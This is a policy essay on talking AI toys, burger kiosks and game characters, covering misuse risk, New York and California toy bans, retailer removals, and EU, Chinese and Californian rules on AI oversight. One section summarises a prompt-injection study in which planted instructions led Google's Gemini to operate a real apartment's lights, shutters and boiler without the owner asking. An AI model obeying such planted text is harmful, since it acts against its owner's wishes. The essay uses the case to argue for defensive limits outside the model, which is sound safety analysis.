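A banned person could turn to a minor product that runs on the same provider's model. The product gives him little extra ability, because he could also use a rival's chatbot or an open-weight model, but it may give him more privacy. OpenAI told the *Journal* that it refers users to law enforcement when it judges the danger credible and real, although the newspaper reported that the authorities weren't told about the users banned in 2025. A referral is much more useful with a name, a payment card and a conversation history than with a burger kiosk's session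 code. The main risk of his using such a product may therefore be that investigators can't find him afterwards, even if the classifier stopped every request.

It is hard to know whether anyone has tried to use a minor product to cause serious harm. None of the well-known failures, from Kumma to Chipotle's Pepper, involved a weapon or a cyberattack. This is only weak evidence that such products are safe from graver misuse, because people share clips of a swearing Darth Vader, but someone who gets help with a poison has good reason to keep quiet. The model's provider might see the requests, but Anthropic's published count of bans doesn't separate people who used its own chatbot from businesses that paid to use its models.

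### When the product can act

All of this assumes that the product can only talk, so a person has to carry out whatever it suggests, and usually needs materials, skill and time to do so. A product that can also buy goods, read messages or control household devices may do harm directly, including to its owner.

In *Invitation Is All You Need*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated this with Google's Gemini assistant. They planted instructions in ordinary material that the assistant later read for its owner. The assistant then turned off the lights, opened the shutters and switched on a boiler in a real apartment, without the owner asking. The researchers had told Google about the weakness in advance, and Google added protections. This was a controlled test of a major company's assistant, which probably gets far more security testing than a cheap toy.

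The marginal-risk argument fails in a case like this. A burglar gains nothing by renting his own copy of Gemini, because it isn't connected to anyone else's front door. He needs the assistant that controls the owner's lock. The model's knowledge matters less here than what the owner has allowed it to do, so a small model that can open a door may be more dangerous than a much stronger one that can only chat.

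The provider's classifiers also help less, because a request to unlock a door contains nothing about weapons or hacking and looks the same whether it comes from the owner or from text that someone else planted. Clear instructions are not enough either. In Kaya and colleagues' study, they did little to protect the chatbots that could take actions.

The better protections are limits outside the model. For software that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI advises developers to check each proposed action against what the user has approved, refuse anything unauthorised and pause for a person's decision when the case is unclear. If the check stops working, the action shouldn't go ahead. A toymaker could apply the same advice more simply. If a toy bear can order batteries, its software could require a parent's approval for each purchase and set a monthly limit that the model can't change.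 A child or a stranger might still get the bear to try to order a thousand batteries, but the order wouldn't go through without the parent's approval.

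## What do laws and retailers now demand of these products?

New York and California have both passed multi-year bans on AI toys, but neither ban starts before Christmas 2026. Retailers moved faster. By early December, Amazon had removed most children's AI toys from its site and begun requiring brands to get approval before selling one. All these measures target children's toys, and the two state bans cover only toys that act like companions. They don't apply to a burger kiosk that uses the same AI model, or to most game characters.

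### New York's five-year ban

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's ban on "chatbot toys" on 24 November 2026. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Chatbot Toys* (2026) bars anyone from making, distributing or selling these toys in the state, or holding them for sale. The ban starts on 22 February 2027, the 90th day after signing, and lapses five years later. It covers both online and physical shops, according to *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026). Because the ban starts after the holiday season, Hochul used the signing to warn parents about toys already on sale.

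A chatbot toy is a children's toy with a built-in "AI companion". The law uses the federal definition of a children's toy, which covers products intended for play by children aged 12 or under. It takes its definition of an AI companion from an existing state law, the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025). That definition covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained, human-like relationship with the user. The system must do this by remembering earlier conversations and preferences, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about the user's personal life.

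The word "and" links these three behaviours, so a toy that lacks one of them may be legal. Memory is probably the easiest to remove, and toys such as Miko 3 already have very little. A toymaker that wanted to keep selling in New York could wipe the toy's memory after each session and tell the model not to ask how the child feels. These changes would make the toy less of a companion, but they wouldn't stop it from explaining how to light a match. A court might reject this reading if the toymaker advertised the toy as a best friend.

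The ban therefore fits poorly with the reasons Hochul gave. At the signing she spoke of toys "saying harmful things, planting ideas" and talking explicitly, much as testers had found. But explicit talk doesn't make a toy illegal under this law, whereas the combination of remembering the child, asking about her feelings and chatting about her family does, even if the toy never says anything harmful. The definition fits the worry about emotional attachment much better, although there is less evidence of that harm in children than of bad answers.

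Only the state's attorney general can enforce the ban. The attorney general can ask a court to stop the sales and impose a civil penalty of up to $15,000 a day for each violation, without having to prove that the toy injured anyone. The law doesn't specify whether ten toys on a shelf count as one violation or ten.

It is also unclear who would pay. The ban applies to everyone, but the attorney general can act only against an "operator", meaning someone who operates or provides an AI companion in a children's toy. That plainly includes a toymaker that runs the bear's server. A court would have to decide whether it also includes a shop that stocks the bear, or a provider such as OpenAI that rents out the model. Families who already own an AI toy can probably keep using it, because the ban doesn't mention using a toy or running its server.

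New York has a second law that may cover some products outside the toy ban, because it applies based on the user's age and the chatbot's features, whether or not the chatbot is inside a toy. Hughes reports that the law, which Hochul signed in October, bans certain unsafe chatbot features for children, including ones that foster emotional dependency, encourage self-harm or involve children in sexually explicit conversations.

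### California's moratorium

California's governor approved Senate Bill 867 on 10 September 2026. Until 1 January 2031, it bans making, selling, exchanging or stocking for sale any toy that includes a "companion chatbot" (GovBuddy, *SB 867*, 2026). The text gives no start date, but California laws passed in a regular session normally take effect the following 1 January, which would be 1 January 2027. That date matches the four-year length given in *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author.

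California defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16, so a talking robot for 14-year-olds would be illegal there but not in New York. The word "marketed" should also cover the Amazon listings that promoted toys for small children despite a teenage age setting, because the promotion itself would count.

California defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. That includes having human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over several interactions. California's definition depends on what the system can do, while New York's depends on what it was designed to do. A toymaker in California would therefore gain little by arguing that it only meant to build a vocabulary tutor if the tutor could also act as a convincing friend. A toy that forgets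 each conversation might still fall outside the definition, since it would struggle to sustain a relationship.

Enforcement differs between California and New York. In California, a person injured by a violation can sue for a court order, lawyers' fees and damages of $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if those are higher, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026). A parent could take a toymaker to court without waiting for the state, but if an illegal toy has not yet harmed anyone, it may be hard to find someone entitled to sue. In New York, the attorney general could act against the same toy immediately, but the ban gives parents no right to sue.

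California's moratorium passed the state Senate unanimously and the Assembly by 74 votes to 1. Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* reports that a Maryland bill to regulate AI toys died and that a federal bill had been introduced.

### The same model outside a toy

Suppose one rented model runs a teddy bear, a game character and a burger kiosk. The kiosk is the simplest case because both states exclude systems used only for customer service. Even if the model can write software or discuss a child's loneliness, neither state treats it as a companion while the restaurant uses it only to take orders.

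California's toy ban doesn't cover software such as game characters, because a toy has to be a physical product. The state's separate rules for companion chatbots exempt a game character only if its replies are limited to the game. The character must also be unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or to keep up a conversation about anything else unrelated to the game.

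A general-purpose model can discuss all of those subjects, so whether the exemption applies depends on how well the guardrails work. Fortnite's Darth Vader talked about Spanish and the Jeep Wrangler in his first hours, so he might well not have qualified. To count as a companion chatbot, he would also have to be able to meet a player's social needs and sustain a relationship. Epic's newer characters forget everything at the end of each round, so Epic has a good argument that they can't sustain a relationship.

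If a game character did count as a companion, its operator could keep offering it, while a toy bear with the same model and personality could not go on sale. The operator would need a procedure for handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. It would have to tell players it knew to be minors that they were talking to an AI and, by default, remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Starting in July 2027, it would also have to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

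California also exempts stand-alone voice assistants, provided they don't sustain a relationship or say things likely to stir the user's emotions. A child could therefore get answers from the same model through an exempt smart speaker. The exemption is defensible if the main danger is that children will treat the product as a friend, but it makes much less sense if the danger is that the model will give them unsafe answers, such as about matches.

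Sellers may also try to relabel their toys. FoloToy's Kumma came without an age range, and a company could sell a similar bear as a desk companion for adults. Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back?* mentions another difficult product, a device that turns any stuffed animal into a "conversational companion". The stuffed animal alone is an ordinary toy, and the seller might claim the device is consumer electronics. That claim would probably fail in either state if the packaging showed a five-year-old hugging a rabbit with the device attached.

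### What the shops did first

On 23 November 2026, the day before Hochul signed New York's ban, a coalition of child-safety groups and experts wrote to the heads of Amazon and eBay, asking them to stop selling AI toys until someone had shown the toys to be safe and to offer refunds to people who had already bought one. Verghese (2026), in *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition*, describes signatories from six continents, and Tangermann (2026), in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*, puts their number at over 155.

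In its letter, the coalition appealed to the precautionary principle, under which a seller has to show that a product is safe before people use it. It said the toys should be "shown to be safe before they reach children", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026), a blog post based on the *Guardian*'s report. The coalition contrasted this with withdrawing toys one at a time after they had done harm.

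One plush bunny illustrates their objection to that approach. Amazon removed the listing after the British group Alliance 4 Children tested the toy and reported its unsafe answers. The group says a different seller listed the bunny again within 48 hours, and Amazon then removed it again. A shop that approves brands in advance can make the seller prove that a toy should be sold, instead of having to find a banned toy each time someone relists it.

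Amazon announced on 2 December that brands selling AI-enabled toys "must be pre-approved and meet additional safety and privacy requirements", according to Giella (2026) in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*. The company also removed toys from Miko, Curio, Ebloma, Ropet, GoLabs, Alilo, Contixo and Fitkol. Less than two weeks earlier, it had relied on third-party sellers to obey the law.

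Amazon's rule depends on the type of product and apparently on whom the seller says it is for, since AI companions marketed to adults stayed on the site. Amazon also made little distinction between toys based on test results. Alilo's bunny had failed PIRG's tests two years running, while one of Curio's toys had refused to answer almost all the testers' questions about dangerous objects. Curio's toys had other faults, including an always-open microphone, and Amazon may have wanted to remove the whole category first and review individual toys later.

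Rachel Franz of Fairplay, one of the groups behind the letter, was pleased but said that a few toys had slipped through. She also said it was unclear how Amazon would decide which brands to approve, and wanted the company to make the process public and involve experts in child development. In *Amazon acknowledges that AI toys for kids is a dangerous wild west*, Ulanoff (2026) compares the new screening to the kind Amazon might reserve for fire extinguishers and life jackets. This comparison may slightly overstate how rigorous the screening is. A laboratory can test a life jacket against a published standard, but there is no agreed test for an AI toy, and its maker can change the model the week after approval.

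Walmart and Macy's made similar moves about two weeks before Amazon, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Tightens AI Toy Rules After Child-Safety Investigations* (2026). On 4 December, Fairplay announced that eBay was also removing AI toys for children. *Breaking News* (Verghese, 2026) reports that Fairplay looked forward to helping eBay implement the change, which suggests that the removal was not finished.

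For a small toymaker, retailers' decisions may matter more than the laws do. If Amazon drops its toy in December, the toymaker loses sales in the busiest month of the year, and Amazon doesn't need a court's approval. But a retailer can also reverse its policy without announcing it, and a toymaker can still sell through its own website, where the retailer's rules don't apply.

### What Europe and China require

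In the European Union, a talking toy has to satisfy both toy law and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The EU adopted a new Toy Safety Regulation in 2025, but it applies only from August 2030. Until then, the older toy rules, written before toys ran on general-purpose models, remain in place. The new regulation makes toymakers assess the risks that digital toys pose to children's mental health, as well as physical dangers. It allows companies to sell AI toys if they can show that the toys are safe.

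Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age, to distort their behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. This is narrower than Brookings' summary, which says the Act bans "voice-activated toys that encourage dangerous behaviour in children". The ban could cover a toy that urged a child to climb out of a window, but it probably wouldn't cover a toy bear that answered a question about where families keep matches, because the bear wouldn't have pushed the child to do anything.

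The AI Act's "high-risk" rules would go further by requiring companies to manage risks, test the system, keep records and arrange for human oversight. These rules cover AI in a toy if the AI is the regulated product or one of its safety components, and if toy law requires an outside body to assess the product. Toymakers can usually assess their own toys when recognised European standards cover all the relevant risks. No such standard covers what a chatbot tells a child, so a toy with a chatbot may well need an outside assessment. Lawyers could still dispute whether the chatbot is a safety component.

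These product rules were due to apply from August 2027, but the EU has since moved to delay them to August 2028, so they will give parents in the EU little extra protection for the next two Christmases. Brookings also suggests that all educational AI is high-risk, but the Act's list concerns uses such as admitting students and marking their work, and probably doesn't include a toy rabbit that sets sums for fun.

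Game characters and kiosks are not toys under EU law, but the EU AI Act still generally requires companies to make clear that people are talking to an AI. The Act also places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally, whatever product the service is in. Services would need a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor, and would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The rules could apply to a talking bear or a game character that behaves like a friend, but would not apply to a kiosk that only takes orders.

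The table compares the measures by what brings a product under them. None of them depends on how capable the product's model is.

| Measure | What triggers it | Start | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's ban | A toy for ages 12 and under, designed as a companion | 22 February 2027, for five years | Kiosks, most game characters, possibly toys without memory |
| California's moratorium | A physical toy for under-16s that can act as a companion | 1 January 2027, until 2031 | Kiosks, video games, simple voice assistants |
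| Amazon's approval rule | An AI-enabled toy sold on Amazon | Announced 2 December 2026 | AI companions marketed to adults, sales elsewhere |
| EU Toy Safety Regulation | Any toy, with or without AI | August 2030 | Kiosks, video games |
| EU high-risk rules | AI in a toy that needs outside assessment | August 2027 originally, with a delay to August 2028 | Toys whose makers may assess them themselves |
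| China's draft rules | A human-like personality and emotional interaction | Draft of December 2025 | Kiosks that only take orders |

### Would standards work better than a ban?

Brookings proposes that governments regulate AI toys instead of banning them. The rules would cover what data a toy collects and where it goes, how the toy responds when a child is upset or confused, and how it adds to the child's relationships with people instead of replacing them. An inspector could check the data by examining the company's systems. Testers could check the responses by playing recordings of children saying "I'm sad" a few hundred times and counting the bad replies. The effect on relationships would be much harder to check, because someone would have to follow families for months or years.

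The strongest evidence for this approach is how much the toys differ. FoloToy fixed its bear after outsiders published the toy's failures, but Alilo didn't fix its rabbit. A ban applies equally to both toys, so a toymaker gains nothing in New York or California by improving its filters. Some children may also turn to a parent's ChatGPT account, which lacks the toymaker's restrictions.

California's retailers and a business group that campaigns on liability registered as opponents when a state committee considered the moratorium in June, but no toymaker did. In public, toymakers such as Curio and Play Tech AI have mostly asked for clearer rules.

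The Civil Justice Association of California, a business group, complained that the definition of a toy could cover products that merely have interactive features. It expected the vague wording to cause lawsuits without making children safer. The legislature partly addressed this by narrowing the definition from any product intended for play by children under 18, as the bill read in June, to only physical products for children under 16. But the phrase "capable of meeting a user's social needs" is still vague, and a toymaker can't easily test for it before launch.

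The California Retailers Association wanted shops to be liable only if they knowingly sold a banned toy, but the enacted ban has no such condition. The association has a point about small shops, since a shopkeeper can't tell from the box whether a toy bear retains past conversations. The argument is less persuasive for a company like Amazon. Campaigners found about 50 AI toys on its American site by reading the listings, and a rule that protects sellers who don't know what they are selling would discourage them from checking.

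The advocates mainly answer that there are no standards to test against yet. Children Now, which sponsored the California bill, argues that a temporary ban gives experts and lawmakers time to write them, and denies that it will chill innovation. R.J. Cross of PIRG, quoted by Tangermann, says more broadly that there is no consensus on how AI should be in children's lives, or whether it should be there at all. A campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026) adds that parents can't leave these safety decisions to corporations, a view supported by the bunny's return to Amazon after 48 hours.

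The American Academy of Pediatrics' California branch goes further. It argues that companion toys differ from ordinary ones because their makers design them to simulate an emotional bond, and young children may not understand that they are dealing with a machine. If the bond is the problem, a better content filter won't solve it. A toy that safely answers every question about knives could be the most worrying one, because the child trusts it more. The branch adds that the moratorium does not cover educational technology or ordinary interactive toys.

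This is a better argument for a ban than the clips of toy bears discussing matches, because FoloToy has shown that a company can fix those answers. But the evidence for it is weaker, because nobody has yet done long-term studies of children. A temporary ban still seems reasonable until someone does, since nobody has shown that children lose much by waiting four years for these toys.

The bigger weakness is that neither New York's ban nor California's requires anyone to study these toys or set standards while it is in force. An earlier draft of the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Chatbot Toys* included a study by several state agencies, but the final law dropped it. When the bans end in 2031 and 2032, lawmakers could have the same argument again with little new evidence.

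The bans may make that evidence harder to collect. New York forbids distributing a chatbot toy and makes no exception for research, so it is unclear whether a university there could lend talking bears to a few hundred families and study the effects. California forbids making the toys, even for sale in another state, so a company there that wanted researchers to test a safer bear would have to manufacture it elsewhere.

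## Should oversight follow the product's importance or the model's capability?

New York's and California's toy bans depend on what a product is for and who plays with it, not how capable its model is. Other laws apply to a model because of what it can do, whether it is used in a hospital or a teddy bear. Both approaches have serious defenders, and each fails to cover some products that can hurt people.

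### Newsom's objection

On 29 September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have required developers of large AI models, and companies supplying the computing power to train them, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. Fortune (2024) reported that he wanted a future bill to cover only AI used in those ways.

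If oversight depended only on a model's capability, an inspector would have no reason to spend more time on a hospital than on a restaurant that uses the same model to take burger orders. Yet the same mistake can do more harm in the hospital. Suppose the model confuses two similar names on a list. The restaurant's customer gets onion rings instead of fries and complains, while the hospital's patient may get the wrong drug, and perhaps nobody notices until she is ill.

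Inspectors' time is also limited. Hospital systems need reviewers who understand both software and medicine, and checking kiosks leaves those reviewers less time for hospitals. Meanwhile, the kiosk's owner faces delays and paperwork for protection that most customers don't need. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who opposed SB 1047, made the broader argument that it would harm American innovation. Her own AI start-up had raised $230 million, which gave her a stake in the outcome but doesn't refute her argument.

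The "high-risk" part of the EU's AI Act works roughly as Newsom wanted. Its extra requirements are meant to make a system safe for its intended use, according to the European Commission's guidance on AI agents.

Newsom's objection is more convincing about kiosks in general than about the bill he vetoed. SB 1047 placed duties on the companies that developed the models and imposed none on restaurants. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the bill did not restrict "basic functions". It might still have affected kiosk owners indirectly. The bill required developers to take steps against misuse of their models by others, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Developers could have passed on the cost or turned small customers away.

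Newsom also thought strong models needed rules, and wrote that California had to adopt safety protocols before a catastrophe happened. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, so a law covering only large models could make people feel safer than they were.

### The case for checking the model

The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, argues that the differences that matter come from the models themselves, not their creators or users, and that the risks cut across industries. Chipotle's ordering assistant, a harmless example, could write Python. A regulator who classified it by importance would have grouped it with burger kiosks and missed that capability.

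A product's maker is also usually the one who judges its importance before it goes on sale, and the maker has less work to do if it decides the product is unimportant. Some Amazon sellers gave toys for three-year-olds an age setting of 16 to 18. An honest maker can also misjudge a product's importance, because people may use it for something the maker didn't intend. A company may design a toy bear to tell stories, but a lonely child may talk to it about what happens at home.

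The most practical argument is that one check on a model can cover many products. The consumer group PIRG found more than 20 toys that ran on OpenAI's models. If those models would explain how to make a nerve agent, more than 20 toymakers would each have to discover this and block it, and few have the chemistry expertise to do so. OpenAI can test for it once, and its fix reaches every toy that uses the model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes this view of the gravest risks, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether someone can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon "depends on what safeguards its developers put in place".

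But if OpenAI's check misses something, all of those toys have the fault. The check also can't find faults that lie outside the model. Curio's toy misheard a sad three-year-old and answered her by calling itself a happy little bot, which a perfect test of the language model would not have prevented. Checking the model makes most sense for finding rare, dangerous knowledge and much less for judging how a toy treats a child.

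A capability rule also needs a threshold, and any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The Institute for Law & AI points out that governments set speed limits even though nothing special happens between 65 and 66 miles per hour. That is fair, but speed can be measured directly. Lawmakers have mostly measured the amount of computation used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

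### Europe's line at 10^25

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Such a risk comes from abilities like those of the most advanced models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread through products built on the model. *Article 55* requires these providers to test the model, including by attacking it, and to assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and protect the model against theft and other security failures.

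The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23

This is about a fourteenth of the threshold, so a toy bear could run on such a model without anyone having had to test it for systemic risk. Yet models of this size now do better on standard exams than the GPT-3 that OpenAI once kept behind a waiting list. The provider of such a model would still have some basic duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* puts the cutoff for a general-purpose model at about 10^23 operations, with exceptions in both directions.

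The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing systemic risk. Under an annex to the EU AI Act, it must consider test results, how autonomously the model works, which tools it can use and how many people use it. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. A cheap model that thousands of toy and kiosk makers rent could therefore attract the Commission's attention partly because it is so widely used, so the EU rule does not depend on capability alone.

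Comparing models with "the most advanced" ones causes a problem for minor products, because the most advanced models keep improving. If the Commission raises the threshold to keep up, older models will drop below it even though their capabilities haven't changed. A model that can explain a poison in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2028, when a toymaker may be able to rent it for almost nothing. For products that use older models, a rule based on specific dangerous abilities would work better than one based on a model's rank.

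### What California settled for

After his veto, Newsom turned to a working group of researchers that Li helped to lead. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), outlined an approach called "trust but verify", in which companies design and disclose their own safeguards and public bodies check their claims. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the group wanted proportionate rules and cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size, such as its headcount.

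The resulting law, Senate Bill 53, uses both kinds of threshold. According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times Europe's figure, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Lawmakers had first set the revenue threshold at $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

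The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in another analysis that the bill requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks but doesn't set a standard they must meet. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

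SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have, which probably helps explain why Newsom could sign it in 2025. It places no requirements on a burger kiosk, but it also does very little about the risks of talking toy bears. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. If a fault in a popular model led 60 children in 60 different homes to play with matches, a court might well treat this as 60 incidents. Harm to children's friendships or feelings would not count, however many children were affected.

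A modest reporting requirement could help with toys. A developer's published report on a new model must state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). If the report rules out products for children, a toymaker that used the model anyway would find it hard to claim it didn't know about the restriction.

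*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), written a year after SB 53 passed, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later legislation and says it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. It adds that California still has to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### Amodei's plan and Sacks's reply

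Amodei's essay, published on 30 November 2026, proposes much stronger oversight through new laws based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, limits on using AI to build better AI, and a slower pace for the strongest models.

Under the proposal Parekh (2026) describes in *AI*, government agencies or testers they license would examine frontier models for dangers involving biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and national security. The government could block a model's release or even its training. In September, Amodei also considered limits on the computing power companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers blocking models that reach a set level of capability without matching safeguards. This would suit minor products better than a ranking does because, if lawmakers left that level unchanged, a model would still need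 the safeguards after it became cheap enough for a toy.

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies shape the rules to keep smaller rivals out. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his complaint about "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". Sacks thought the plan wouldn't work at all for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting.

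Sacks is right about fixed costs. A $5 million evaluation would take 1% of a company's revenue if it brings in $500 million, but a company with $4 million in revenue couldn't pay for it. Most toymakers, though, rent a model and train nothing, so a rule about training would cost them only what their provider passed on. A game studio that fine-tunes an open-weight model for its wizard character is closer to the businesses he has in mind. Europe has largely avoided this problem. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less.

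VandeHei and Allen also report the safety advocates' answer, that small models can be risky too, especially if anyone can download and customise them until few guardrails are left. This doesn't refute Sacks, because a small model can be dangerous even when its maker can't afford a frontier laboratory's tests. In that case, somebody else may have to do the testing.

The plan would suit Anthropic better than it would suit a start-up, so Sacks has reason to be suspicious. But Amodei also says that obeying the rules shouldn't protect AI companies from lawsuits, which would be an odd thing to ask for if he only wanted to make things easier for Anthropic.

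### Exposure and reach

Oversight could instead depend on exposure, meaning how many people use a product, how young they are and how long they use it. California's working group included the number of commercial users among its possible thresholds, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, and the criteria in the AI Act's annex include the numbers of business users and registered end-users.

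A product's measured importance depends heavily on whether the law counts users or hours of use. Suppose a burger chain's kiosks take 270,000 orders a day, at two minutes each. Suppose also that 100,000 children each have fifty 15-second exchanges a day with a talking toy bear. The kiosks serve more people, but the bears account for about 21,000 hours of conversation a day, compared with 9,000 for the kiosks. Over a year, each child spends about 76 hours with the bear, while a customer who orders a burger every week spends less than two hours with the kiosk.

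Neither the annex nor the working group's example distinguishes a three-year-old from an adult. Counting registered users would also undercount the people exposed, because a family may share one account for its toy bear and kiosk customers don't register. An exposure rule also gives the earliest buyers the least protection, because nobody knows how many children will use a toy until it has sold.

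Reach, meaning what the model can act on, is easier to check in advance. An inspector can list the tools that a product's software gives the model, such as a payment system or a door lock. The European Commission's *Recital 111* includes autonomy and access to tools among the factors for designating a model, and the Commission's guidance on agents adds that these two factors can be decisive. A rule based on reach would cover the small model that can open a front door, but it would miss harm done through words alone, such as a toy bear explaining how to light a match.

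### A bear, a kiosk and a loan

A talking bear for three-year-olds runs on a lightweight general-purpose model from a large provider and can only talk. A burger kiosk uses the same model to take orders and payments. A bank uses a small model from 2019 to score loan applications, and its software rejects every applicant below a certain score without human review.

The loan tool can't hold a conversation and wouldn't attract much public attention. But if it wrongly refuses 2% of 50,000 applicants a year, 1,000 people are denied loans they should have received. Some will lose a house or a business as a result, and most will never learn that the score was wrong.

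| Rule | Talking bear | Burger kiosk | Loan-screening tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | Misses it if officials regard toys as trivial | Leaves it mostly alone | Catches it |
| Capability | Catches dangerous knowledge if the model is above the threshold, but misses how the bear treats a child | Treats it like the bear | Misses it |
| Exposure | Catches it once it has sold well | Catches it by number of customers, hardly by hours each | Misses it if the rule counts hours of use |
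| Reach | Misses it | Checks orders and payments | Catches it, because the score decides the loan |

A capability test works worst for the loan tool, whose model is too small for SB 53 or the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models to apply. Newsom's test clearly covers it, because lending is a critical decision that uses sensitive data, and the AI Act lists credit scoring as high-risk for much the same reason. But the bank still has little to worry about for now. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems have been delayed until 2 December 2027. The Act also generally exempts private companies' older systems until their design changes significantly, so an old model can escape a rule based on importance just because of its age.

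The bear is a problem for the importance rule, but the rule's defenders can say that a toy for three-year-olds is important because of who uses it. Newsom seems to have accepted something like this, since he approved California's moratorium on companion toys in 2026. The importance rule then covers the bear, but importance now includes much of what exposure measures.

The kiosk is the product officials should be able to leave mostly alone, but it still carries some risk. A customer with a nut allergy may ask it what is in the sauce, and a confident wrong answer could kill her. Officials would probably miss this danger under three of the rules. They would classify the kiosk as fast food under the importance rule, examine the model under the capability rule, and examine orders and payments under the reach rule. An exposure rule might at least lead someone to test the kiosk, but the test would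 reveal the problem only if the tester thought to ask about nuts. The restaurant knows that some customers have allergies and could make the kiosk show a fixed list of ingredients instead of letting the model answer.

### Splitting the job

A restaurant with an AI kiosk is well placed to deal with allergy risks, while a model provider such as OpenAI or Google is well placed to deal with the risk that the model helps someone make a nerve agent. Each can do little about the other's risk. This suggests making the provider responsible for the model's dangerous abilities and the product maker responsible for whether the product suits its users.

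Maria Basso of the World Economic Forum told Gao that it is hard to establish a single, clear line of responsibility for AI. In Basso's view, the organisation offering the final product and the company supplying the technology must both answer for it, while governments make sure that someone is supervising.

With the talking bear, it would often be clear whether the model provider or the toymaker was responsible. The provider would have to explain why its training and classifiers failed if the bear helped someone make a poison. If the bear answered a sad child with a cheerful slogan, the toymaker would have to explain why it chose that speech recogniser and whether it had tested the bear with three-year-olds. The bank alone would have to answer for its loan tool, because no large provider is involved.

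OpenAI already tells toymakers that they are responsible for keeping minors safe, which sounds similar to dividing duties by law. R.J. Cross of PIRG objects that this leaves children's safety to companies that nobody has vetted. A law dividing duties could still work, but it would have to make toymakers show their test results to someone and make providers do more than write a sentence in their terms of use.

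The AI Act contains parts of such a system. A provider must tell the companies that build on its model what tasks the model is meant for, which uses it forbids, how to integrate it and what data went into it. The information must be good enough for those companies to understand the model's abilities and limits and meet their own obligations. FoloToy's customers could find out less than this about the model in their bear. SB 53 applies to model developers but not to product makers, and it doesn't make developers liable for what others do with their models.

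### What would it cost a small toymaker?

A toymaker could do a basic test of its bear cheaply by running 1,000 conversations of twenty exchanges each. At the September 2026 price of GPT-6 Luna, the 20,000 replies would cost about $4. Having a person read them at ten seconds each would take about 56 hours and cost roughly $1,700 at $30 an hour. If none of the conversations went wrong, the toymaker could say with reasonable confidence that fewer than 0.3% of similar ones would. It would still need to try the bear with some real children, which takes more care and money.

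An outside evaluation costs more, and Sacks's point about fixed costs applies here. At $50,000, an evaluation would cost a company that sells 2,000 bears $25 per bear, a quarter of the price of FoloToy's Kumma. A company that sells 200,000 would pay 25 cents per bear. The lawyer Pendley proposes repeating the evaluation whenever the model changes. Three changes in a year would cost the small company another $75 per bear.

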